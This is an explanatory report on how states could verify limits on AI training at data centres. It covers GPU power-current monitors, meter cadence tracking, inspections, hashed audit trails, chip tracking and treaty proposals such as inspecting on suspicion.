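Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach and built the detector using only examples of the declared work. It flags anything else, so the verifier needs no examples of training or of disguises. Scher and Thiergart had proposed a check of this kind, but Kimpson found no earlier test of it with sensors outside the chip.

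Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 at about 200,000 samples a second. The declared activity was idling and running a small language model (168 million parameters) to process prompts and generate answers. The detector divides the current into five-second windows, starting a new one every second, and scores how much each window differs from the declared activity. Kimpson used recordings from a separate day to set the threshold so that the detector would flag 5% of declared windows. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

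In the main test, he hid bursts of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in a workload declared as answer generation. The monitor detected all 188 bursts he scored. Some began while an alarm was already on, and for the others the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on the same day, but the chip was idle for most of that time. The chip spent less than half an hour generating answers, during which the monitor raised no alarms. A test that short is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 false alarms an hour, or 150 a day. Nobody has yet shown that the rate stays low while a chip is serving users.

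The method also depends heavily on the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for nearly all of the declared idle time, so the mistake was obvious. When he used idle recordings to set the threshold but did not include them among the examples of declared work, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 bursts. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working.

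He suggests that a verifier test the monitor by running known training on the chip, preferably training that closely resembles the declared activity. Inspectors would also have to watch the original recordings to be sure they contained no training. The recordings would need to be spread over several days, because a reference based on about four minutes of answer-writing flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

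An alarm from this monitor means that the work was undeclared, but it does not prove that the work was training. When Kimpson ran other undeclared software, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. He compares an alarm to what the IAEA calls an anomaly, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself establish a violation.

### Following the cadence at a facility meter

A probe on every chip would require thousands of sensors inside the servers. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether one meter on the supply to a rack or a whole site could detect training from the rhythm of its power draw. They had no recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated the power draw of training with a model from Ko and Zhu's study of grid oscillations, and that of inference with a model of their own.

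A perfectly steady cadence would be easy to detect. Any power trace can be broken down into oscillations of different frequencies, and a steady cadence concentrates much of its power in a narrow frequency band, which appears as a sharp line. In practice, an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole cluster for anything from seconds to hours, and these changes in cadence spread the line over many frequencies.

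Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method for following such a line from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. They cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds each. In every slice they measure the power at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. The brightness of a frequency is

L = ln(power at that frequency ÷ median power in the slice)

The tracker then looks for the best path through the slices, with one frequency in each. A path earns the brightness of every frequency it passes through and loses one point for each step to a neighbouring frequency. Its score is

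V = (total brightness − total steps) ÷ number of slices

Suppose the line moves up one step, where its brightness is 3, and the brightness at the old frequency is 0.5. A path that follows the line gains 3 − 1 = 2 points, while one that stays gains 0.5, so the best path follows the line. Inference also produces bright spots, but they are scattered at random, and a path that jumped between them would lose most of its points. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without trying them all.

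In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, one large job used 90% of the computing power, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The tracker had to classify the large job as training or inference, with the alarm threshold set so that 1% of benign five-minute windows exceeded it. It detected every training run when the cadence was steady or wandered moderately, and 96% at the largest wander tested. For a simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency, detection fell from 98% to 23% under moderate wander.

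Detection also depends on how fast the meter is.

| Meter | Training runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 or more samples a second, no averaging | close to 100% |
| 20 samples a second, each averaged over half a second | 94% |
| 20 samples a second, each averaged over one second | 32% |
| 1 sample a second, no averaging | 33% |

The minimum is therefore two samples a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A reading averaged over one full cycle always contains the same mixture of high and low power, so the cycle disappears from the record. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 samples a second. Either rate is low for an electrical instrument.

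Satellite images and electricity bills cannot capture this cadence. At one cycle a second, an hourly reading averages 3,600 cycles and a monthly bill about 2.6 million, while a satellite image shows only a single moment. Continuous thermal video would probably not help either, because the cooling equipment evens out second-to-second changes in heat before they reach the outside. A utility with fast instruments on the site's own connection could record the cadence, as Dominion's measurements suggest, but a foreign verifier would need the utility's cooperation.

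### From five-minute windows to a whole day

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window is too high if every window can set off an alarm. A day has 288 of these windows, so a site that never trains would still produce about three false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year. If the windows are independent, the chance of a day without a false alarm is 0.99²⁸⁸, or about 6%.

Raising the threshold is impractical. Keeping the risk of a false alarm to 0.1% a day would require a threshold that only about one benign window in 288,000 exceeds. A verifier would need a vast number of benign recordings to find that threshold, and would then miss more real training.

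The verifier can do better by combining evidence from many windows. An innocent site should produce about three flagged windows a day, and if the windows are independent, the chance of ten or more is below 0.1%. A hidden run that is flagged in only 10% of windows would produce about 29 a day. The verifier could therefore ignore single flagged windows and investigate a site after ten in a day.

Kimpson and colleagues use a more flexible version of this idea. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated innocent windows and calculate p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. The window then contributes a factor of

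e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

and the tracker multiplies the factors together as the day goes on.

| Rank of the window among innocent ones | p | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than all 5,000 | 0.0002 | 35 |
| At the top 1% | 0.01 | 5 |
| At the top 25% | 0.25 | 1 |
| In the middle | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Lowest | 1 | 0.5 |

The system raises an alarm when the running product passes 1,000. Undisguised training usually scores higher than every innocent window, so it triggers the alarm after two windows, or ten minutes (35 × 35 = 1,225). At an innocent site, an occasional high score multiplies the product by about 5, but the ordinary windows that follow soon reduce it again.

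The formula for e makes the average factor at an innocent site equal to 1. If the windows are also independent, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches (Ville's inequality). A simulation of 2,000 innocent days produced three false alarms (0.15%), which is consistent with that limit.

Combining windows also helps against an operator who tries to hide. Against the strongest evasion method Kimpson and colleagues found, the system caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped even with more time, because their windows looked too much like innocent ones for the product to grow.

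This approach also needed 93% more compute to reach the same training result in a test on a model with 30 million parameters. If the same increase held for a frontier model, a run that would otherwise take 41 days on a 100 MW site would take about 79. But it may not hold for frontier models, which are thousands of times larger, and a cleverer operator might find a method that needs less extra compute.

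### Innocent loads with the same rhythm

The low false-alarm rate applies to random fluctuations in ordinary inference. Some benign activities have a regular rhythm, and monitoring them for longer makes a false alarm more likely because every window adds misleading evidence against the operator. Similarly, averaging more seismic readings could not correct for the difference between the rock in Nevada and in Kazakhstan.

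Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that have a regular cycle but train no model. They tested three classifiers, all more elaborate than the tracker alone, and each classifier labelled each load as training in at least 97% of traces. Three of the five loads could easily occur at a compliant site: a repeating calculation unrelated to AI, a hardware power controller, and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals.

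| Innocent source of a cadence | Why it repeats | What could help to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Power controllers in the chips | They adjust power in a loop, at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second on one A100 | Tests of the hardware with known work |
| Scientific or other non-AI computing | The program repeats the same calculation | Job records, or a repeat of the job under observation |
| Scheduled requests to a model | Software sends them at fixed intervals | Logs of requests |
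| Bulk inference, such as testing a model on thousands of questions | Many chips process batches in step | Job records and the stored answers |
| Permitted training or fine-tuning | It has the same cycle as prohibited training | The licence or declaration, and a record of the job's size |

The power controllers should matter less at a large site. Each chip's controller runs independently, so their combined power swing grows only with the square root of the number of chips, while the swing from a synchronous training run grows in proportion to the number. Bulk inference is harder to rule out as a source of large swings, because its chips may work in sync.

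Permitted training is the hardest case, because the tracker can show that a large synchronous job is running but not whether it is licensed. The verifier has to go back to total energy to judge the job's size, which leaves room for a lot of hidden computation.

Another of the five loads ran every step of training and then discarded the updated parameters. Its power trace was identical to that of real training. An operator has little reason to run such a load, but the test shows that the method can detect only a schedule that looks like training.

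Searches for gravitational waves face a similar problem with regular disturbances from their own equipment, so researchers keep a list of known frequencies to discount. Kimpson and colleagues suggest making such a list for each data centre. Compiling one would require access to the site, and ignoring a frequency would also mean missing any training that produces a signal at that frequency.

### Simulated sites and smoothed power

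Nobody has yet tried the tracker on a real data centre. The alternation between high and low power is well established, and *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) reproduces a measured trace showing it in a large H100 job. The simulated power drops by an average of 30% in each cycle. This may understate real drops, since Krajacic and colleagues cite reports of training loads that vary between 10% and 100% of their rated power.

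The inference model has much weaker support. Kimpson and colleagues built it from published descriptions of how servers handle requests and did not check it against measured power. They deliberately made it noisy, which should make training harder to detect. But the false-alarm rate depends on how often real inference produces a steady rhythm, and their simulated inference has none, so the model cannot be used to estimate that rate. A verifier would have to reset the threshold at each site, using recordings known to contain no training.

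The tracker may also miss slower power swings, because it searches only down to 0.3 cycles a second, or one cycle every 3.3 seconds. Dominion's 0.4 cycles a second falls within that range, but some of the large H100 jobs had much slower swings. A verifier could cover them by using longer slices.

Power smoothing could weaken the signal even if nobody is trying to hide, because some utilities now limit how far a site's power may swing. According to Cheerla, Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, allows a site no more than 10 MW of swing at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. By the formula that Krajacic and colleagues use, a 100 MW site whose power drops by 30% in each cycle would have a main oscillation of roughly 11 to 19 MW, depending on how much of each cycle the chips spend computing, so its operator would probably have to reduce the swing.

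Removing about half of the swing would meet that limit, and this need not hide the training. In the simulations, filtering out half of the signal around one frequency lowered detection by at most two percentage points. Filtering out nearly all of the signal at the frequencies that mattered most lowered detection to between 45% and 63%.

Stronger smoothing could erase the cadence. *EasyRider* combines electrical filters with batteries in each rack, so that the load on the grid changes gradually while the chips' power draw continues to swing. An operator would have an innocent reason to install such equipment, and a meter at the site entrance would then record nothing useful.

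The verifier could respond by placing a meter between the batteries and the chips, where the power still swings. A meter on the batteries would also work, because they have to charge and discharge in time with the training. These meters can stay outside the racks if the batteries serve a whole building or row of racks, but they have to go inside if the batteries sit in each rack, as in the *EasyRider* design.

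## What inspectors could establish inside a data centre

Inspectors who enter a data centre to fit a meter can also examine its rooms, machines and records and question its staff. Suppose a team visits the site whose load jumped from 65 to 130 MW, and the operator says the extra 50,000 or so H100s are serving new customers. Nobody can tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, so the inspectors have to compare what they find with the operator's declarations and with records that others hold.

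### Rooms, chips and cables

The inspectors could start with the floor plan. The IAEA checks nuclear plants against their declared designs, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure there are no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centres, where a hidden room might hold undeclared chips. In a finished building, inspectors could also compare the total load of the visible halls with the load at the site entrance. A hidden hall with 5,000 H100s would draw about 6.5 MW, which would make the visible total 5% lower than the load at the entrance. This comparison would miss a hidden hall with its own supply cable if the inspectors had not found the cable.

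Next, inspectors would count chips, and a random sample is enough. If the operator has moved 5% of its declared chips to a secret site, a random sample of 60 serial numbers from its list has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), however long the list is. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would pick racks at random and look up their chips on the list. The manufacturer's sales records would help show whether the list is too short. Baker and colleagues expect chips sold before an agreement to be difficult, because nobody has tracked their owners and locations, and suggest identity numbers that are hard to fake. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would also have inspectors look for tampering and compare their findings with the usage reports that data centres send to regulators.

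Inspectors could tell from the cables and switches how many chips can work together on one job. A large training run needs fast links among thousands of chips, while serving users needs them only within small groups. If the new halls have slow links between groups, they are poorly suited to a single large run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) notes that Scher and Thiergart have considered using network equipment to enforce such a limit. If the links between groups are also fast, the halls could do either kind of work.

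After these checks, the team might know that the site holds 100,000 chips that could train one large model together, but it would not know whether anyone had used them for that.

### Logs, repeated work and interviews

Data centres usually keep logs of who ran which job on which chips. In one week, 50,000 chips provide 8.4 million chip-hours. If the logs show 6.3 million chip-hours of customer work and 0.6 million of idling, 1.5 million are unaccounted for. That equals about 9,000 chips running all week, or 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This would exceed the strictest limit in the treaty proposals but none of the others. An operator concealing prohibited work would falsify the logs to account for those hours.

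Belfield describes a test, proposed by Shavit, of whether a chip is busy at a given moment. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be doing undeclared work. The test reveals nothing about the content of that work and cannot show whether the chip was busy earlier.

Inspectors could check declared work by repeating parts of it. The operator would hand over the code, the data and some intermediate results, and the inspectors would rerun randomly chosen segments on computers they trust. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. But an operator might construct data that pass the test without having done the computation, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem. If inspectors distrust the operator's type of chip, the operator could convert its code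 to run on the inspectors' hardware. Simulating the chip instead would take roughly 10,000 times as much computation, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed. Even a perfect match would not show whether the operator had also done undeclared work.

Staff may know about that work. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the GPT-4 paper, 529 in the Llama 3 paper and 1,254 in the Gemini paper. If 200 people know of a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that somebody does is 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%. A violator would therefore keep the group small, which will become easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues still treat interviews as a possible safeguard in their own right, though of unclear effectiveness. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack,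 Trager and colleagues are more doubtful and would use evidence from staff mainly alongside other methods, because it may be unreliable and interviews can leak secrets.

Before leaving, the inspectors could install meters, or network taps that copy the data passing through a cable. As the A100 calculations showed, a meter would narrow the range of possible hidden computation if combined with re-run work and a clock-speed sensor. Neither device would provide data about the week of the jump.

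*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. That rating applies better to some of these checks than to others.

| Check | Secrets it might expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plan | Security arrangements, other tenants | Usable now |
| Chip count | Chip types, numbers and suppliers | Usable now, with gaps for chips already sold |
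| Network layout | How the company builds its clusters | Usable now |
| Logs | Customers' names, research projects | Usable now, but the operator writes the logs |
| Repeated work | Code, training data, model parameters | Needs trusted computers and better tests for fakes |
| Interviews | Anything the staff know | Usable now, with unknown reliability |
| Power meters | Timing and size of workloads | Meters exist; researchers have tested the analysis on a few chips and in simulations |
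| Network taps | All traffic, unless the tap conceals the content | Taps at the building's outside connection are a design proposal; full coverage between chips needs redesigned hardware |

The same paper cites Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits. The top level combines short-notice inspections with destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. They judged this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

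### Evidence that is gone before the visit

A training run leaves nothing like the long-lived radioactive traces of an underground nuclear explosion. The contents of a chip's working memory disappear when the power goes off or another job replaces them, and an operator can stop a job and delete its logs before inspectors arrive. Someone could also carry the trained model out in a pocket. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on a small portable drive. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors check departing trucks but not people.

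An operator could finish a prohibited run after hearing of an inspection and have the chips serving customers by the time inspectors enter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can wait five days to get inside, and in that time 50,000 H100s can complete about 10²⁵ FLOP, one of the proposed limits.

Some evidence lasts longer. The building, chips and cables stay in place, manufacturers keep sales records, and a utility may have hourly readings of the site's load. Together, these set a ceiling on how much computation the site could have done in the week of the jump. Employees remember what they worked on, and the model may be found later if the operator uses it. But a visit that relied on the physical evidence alone would confirm the site's capacity without establishing what it had been used for.

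Inspectors therefore need records that were made at the time of the activity and that the operator cannot rewrite. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that cryptography could make such audit trails hard to falsify. The basic tool is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. Changing any part of the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. The operator sends the verifier the hash immediately and keeps the data. One 32-byte hash a second is only about a gigabyte a year.

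If inspectors later ask about a particular hour, the operator has to produce data that match the hashes from that hour. If it has deleted the data, it cannot do so. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. It could treat missing data the same way.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this idea to a customer who pays another firm to adapt a model. Its system, AFTUNE, records the numbers that pass between blocks of the model's layers and gives the customer hashes of them. The customer can later choose a block and a training step, and a protected area of a processor repeats only that part of the computation. This confirms work that the firm has recorded, but it cannot show that the firm recorded everything it did.

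*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway on the data centre's connection to the outside world. The device would hash and timestamp all traffic in both directions, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. An undeclared job would need data from outside or would send results out, and either would leave traffic that the operator could not explain. The design is still schematic.

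An operator might try to hide information in legitimate traffic, for example by slightly altering the answers a model sends to users. If a site sends out a terabyte a day and the operator can use 1% of it to carry hidden data, smuggling out a two-terabyte model would take 200 days. At 0.01%, it would take about 55 years.

The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses the same figure of 0.01% in its conditions for slowing hidden training at sites that declare only inference. At least one of three measures would have to work:

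- Inspectors repeat the outputs so exactly that less than 0.01% of the capacity for covert messages remains.
- The operator proves what its chips are doing with more than 95% of their computation or memory.
- The system wipes the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a training run loses its progress.

The essay reports no prototype that reaches any of these thresholds.

Inspectors could also be in the building before anything suspicious happens. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies. They would have continuing access to internal systems and training, much as employees do, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a review of the proposal by the law firm Holland & Knight. Such evaluators could ask about a run while it was under way. But Amodei was addressing companies that agree to slow down, and a government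 would probably be far more reluctant to give a rival's inspectors such access.

### Six layers, a neutral data centre and a compute audit

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of evidence: security features built into the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A complete layer could verify compliance by itself, and the others provide backup if it fails. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, three together would have an 88% chance and all six a 98% chance.

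Verification layers help only if they cover every route to a violation. An operator can lie about declared work, declare work that breaks the rules, hide work at a known site or build a secret site. If the layers together catch 90% of violations on most of these routes but only 30% at secret sites, a careful violator will build a secret site. Baker and colleagues treat floor-plan checks, cameras and searches for hidden clusters only as supplements to the layers, because an operator could evade them or because they cover too little.

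Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers (chip security features, taps and sensors) until much more research is done. The security features in today's chips have a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can be added to existing hardware, but fitting one to every chip would mean making and installing millions of them.

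Harack and colleagues concentrate on proving what the chips computed. They propose adding simple verification devices to the network equipment, which would hash all the traffic and be open to inspection by both sides. Another option is confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the result. Either way, the operator would later take the original data to a neutral data centre built and guarded jointly by the parties. Computers there would confirm that the data match the hashes and test whether the work followed the rules.

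The off-chip devices might take as little as several months of focused work, though Harack and colleagues leave open how hard or expensive it would be to install them everywhere. New features inside the chips would take several years. They judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. This is compatible with the rating of physical inspection as deployable now, because a team can already enter and count chips but cannot verify the computations. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed confidential computing, sensors and repeated computation at a meeting in May 2026, so work on the missing parts is under way.

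*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes an audit to check whether AI companies have slowed their research. Each company would log all its computing in chip-hours. Each entry would give the chip type, time and user, and for some kinds of work also the model and data. People and AI systems would then sort the entries into work that makes models more capable and everything else. The company would publish the share of computing in each category, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of some randomly chosen projects. A third-party auditor would check the result. In the paper's example, research on capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20% with one.

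Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. They also want companies to publish the figures where misreporting carries penalties, such as in financial filings. Their main worries include companies doing the work on outside computers or labelling capabilities research as something else. Inspectors at one data centre would not see the outside computers, and Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition of capabilities research.

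The 6% figure is a projection for a proposed system, so it deserves less confidence than an error rate from an experiment. If it refers to a company's total computing, its importance also depends on the company's size. For a company with 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 chips, which would need 39 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. For a company with a million H100s, 6% could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time.

### A yes-or-no answer

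All these designs require access to things that operators want to protect. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it. Logs and traffic may contain customers' questions and documents, and operators may use some halls for military work. Managed access is harder here than under the chemical treaty because the evidence and the secrets are often the same data. For example, a check on how a company trained its model has to process the code, the training data and the weights.

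The host could close some rooms entirely, but this would weaken the inspection. A closed military hall that draws 20 MW could hold about 15,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep AI data centres away from military sites where they can. They also suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify and monitor even if the military moved them to undisclosed places.

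Otherwise, a computer could read the secret data and report only whether the site complied. Baker and colleagues describe how rivals might share such a computer. The verifier would supply, guard and operate it, and the host would control the room around it, blocking cables and radio signals and searching people for storage devices on their way out. For the doubled load, the computer could proceed as follows:

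1. It checks that the operator's data match the hashes from the week of the jump.
2. It checks that the declared jobs account for the site's traffic and its 16.8 million chip-hours.
3. It adds up the operations in each declared training run and compares the totals with the limit.
4. It repeats a random sample of the work.
5. It reports "pass" or "fail".

Yes-or-no answers would protect a model's weights. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, while a trillion 16-bit parameters contain 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 1,000 answers a day, copying the weights would take about 44 million years.

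Smaller secrets take fewer questions to extract. Seven yes-or-no questions that each halve the range are enough to find a number between 1 and 128, such as a model's number of layers. A single answer could reveal that a hall does military work. The operator would therefore want to approve every question in advance, but an operator who knows the test can prepare data that pass it. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the verifier keeps its questions secret and an approved program limits what the questions can do. The program might let a question run the model, for example, but not read individual weights.

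A "fail" might come from a software fault, and checking for one would require revealing more information. Baker and colleagues consider using human auditors who see a limited amount of intermediate data, or AI auditors whose memory the parties could wipe afterwards. They are unsure when AI systems will be reliable enough for this.

A limited version of such testing already exists. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing either side's data. That worked between partners who wanted it to succeed, but protection against a hostile intelligence service would have to be much stronger. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024.

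On a first visit to the site whose load doubled, even a perfectly secure computer could not complete step 1, because nobody had hashed the traffic during the week of the increase. It could check whether the operator's records agree with one another and with the electricity supply, but an operator who had prepared false records that were consistent would pass.

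## Whether an unexplained spike should give a right to inspect

No known agreement gives one state the right to inspect another's data centres. A government that saw the load at a foreign site jump from 65 to 130 MW could ask for an explanation, but the other government would have no duty to give one. Some proposals would allow inspections on suspicion, while others would start with tracking chips or asking for records. Some officials would prefer no change.

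### What governments had agreed by late 2026

When Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House in September, they set up a dialogue between the United States and China on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

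The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. None of these terms provides for inspection. Either side could use the incident channel to ask about an unexplained power load, but nothing Bessent described obliges the other to answer.

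The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September is a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. The European Union's AI Act is binding and lets the European Commission demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, evaluate the models and fine companies that refuse. But it gives no government a right to enter a data centre in the United States or China.

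The American government's control of chip exports also gives it some leverage. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a planned rule for foreign data centres that could provide computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. It would apply to data centres with more capacity than the equivalent of roughly 750 H100s. Operators would have to check who owns and controls their customers, and existing operators would have 90 days to get a licence. The rule could produce useful records of who uses a site, but it is not an inspection agreement and would not put the same duties on American data centres.

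### Suspicion as grounds for a visit

The case for inspecting on suspicion is that missing a violation could do far more harm than an unnecessary visit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, aims to stop anyone from building an AI that could destroy humanity. A wasted visit does almost no harm compared with that danger. Some visits would also show immediately whether the activity is prohibited. An appendix to the draft suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure that none has become a data centre.

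Under the draft, countries would declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and accept continuous monitoring there, whether or not a spike occurred. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, with each 8-bit operation counted in full towards that limit. The operator whose load doubled would have needed approval, with 14 days' notice, to bring in 50,000 chips. The jump would therefore mean either that declared chips had become busier, which on-site monitors could investigate, or that new chips had arrived illegally.

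Challenge inspections would mainly cover undeclared places. A country could request one on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. Once the treaty's Executive Council approved the request, the host would have 24 hours to let the team in. During that time, foreign officials could search vehicles leaving the site. They could also search people leaving it, which the chemical treaty does not allow. Each country would receive at most 20 inspections of this kind a year.

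The draft text is weaker than the argument for it. The Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and could approve an inspection only by consensus. The host would also have to approve the inspectors. Yet the draft lets a country take "Protective Actions", up to military strikes on AI hardware, as a last resort when it has credible evidence of a violation aimed at superintelligence. The country would not need the Council's approval first, though the Council would review the action afterwards. Either member could therefore veto an inspection of a building on its territory but not an attack on it, even though an inspection is the step most likely to show that an attack is unnecessary.

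The deadlines are also long for such a low limit. At half of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours. If the country that has suspicions first used the draft's procedure for raising concerns, which allows 36 hours for an acknowledgement and five days for a clarification, the chips could complete more than 10²⁵ FLOP before the clarification was due.

An argument from enormous stakes also sets no obvious limit on inspections. If missing a violation could mean losing almost everything, a one in a million chance of one would justify a visit, even without any evidence. The argument works best for smelters, where a visit places little burden on the host and gives a clear answer. At a data centre that also does military work, the burden is much greater, and a visit may not reveal what the chips were computing.

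### Tracking chips instead of waiting for spikes

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart would begin with the chips, partly because training can be spread over many sites and few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none leave.

Chips could eventually report their own locations. A chip would answer a signal from a server in a known place, and the delay would show its maximum distance from that server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within 500 km of the server. The method depends on nobody extracting the secret key inside each chip, because anyone who had the key could answer from somewhere else.

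Verifiers would then work out whether a site had enough unexplained chip time for a violation. In a 30-day month, 100,000 H100s provide 72 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 5.6 million chip-hours at half of peak speed, so the operator would have to account for 92% of its chip time to rule out such a run. The share would be 99% for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and 23% for 10²⁶. A violator could spread a run over several months, which would raise these shares.

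Another approach is to limit the network connecting the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. An inspector could check this limit without seeing any code. A power spike at such a site would be much less worrying, because its chips could not efficiently take part in a large run.

This approach avoids most of the ambiguity of a power signal. Scher and Thiergart think classifying work by power draw is probably difficult when a government is trying to deceive the verifier, though temporary access to the code could make it feasible.

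However, it requires far more access than an occasional visit, and countries have to agree to that access before anything suspicious happens. It also misses unregistered chips. The draft treaty estimates that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even 100,000 of them could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in little over two days. An unexplained load may be one of the few signs of such chips, so even a tracking system needs a rule for responding to such a load.

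Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that others can verify and independently audit limits on frontier AI development. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks the technical tools are not ready yet. He writes as a non-expert, but this judgment fits the experiments described earlier. In his view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, until better tools allowed the data centres to turn back on.

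### Records first, inspectors later

In an essay in War on the Rocks, Mark Daley proposes a response in stages. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. The agreement would aim to prevent surprise, and each side could still build more capable models. Laboratories and data centre operators would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint technical office would compare narrow reports from those records with chip inventories and other evidence, and would ask for managed access only if the comparison suggested a violation. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences.

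For a spike, this means the joint office would check the site's records first, and inspectors would visit only if the records did not explain the load.

Daley bases his caution on arms control research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. He explains that they attribute the rarity of arms control agreements to a conflict between verification and security. A state wants to see enough of its rival to know that the rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if the least access that reassures one side is no more than the most that the other can tolerate. This condition is hardest to meet where permitted and forbidden work share a building, as they do in a data centre, and satellite images cannot distinguish the two.

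Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that how bad a technology is in this respect depends partly on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and on how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry. Missile silos are large, fixed and plainly military, so a satellite can count them without exposing much else. A fermentation tank can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may stand in a factory full of trade secrets. Daley places AI between the two. A large cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, but like the tank it can be used for lawful or unlawful work.

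He also describes a problem that was milder under earlier treaties. As software gets better at finding a hidden training run in power readings, it also gets better at extracting secrets from them. For example, a year of high-frequency readings from a data centre might show when a company started each run, how long it lasted and how often the equipment failed. A rival could keep the readings and analyse them again with better software. Blurring the data would protect the company but leave more doubt about compliance, and politicians who opposed the agreement could use that doubt to demand more access.

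Daley's answer is a design requirement he calls "filterability". The system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored side should be able to check what others collected, kept and passed on. A meter that takes two readings a second produces 172,800 a day. If a sealed device analysed them and released only "alarm" or "no alarm", the foreign government would learn one bit. Daley concedes that it is still conjecture whether such a filter could resist a hostile state.

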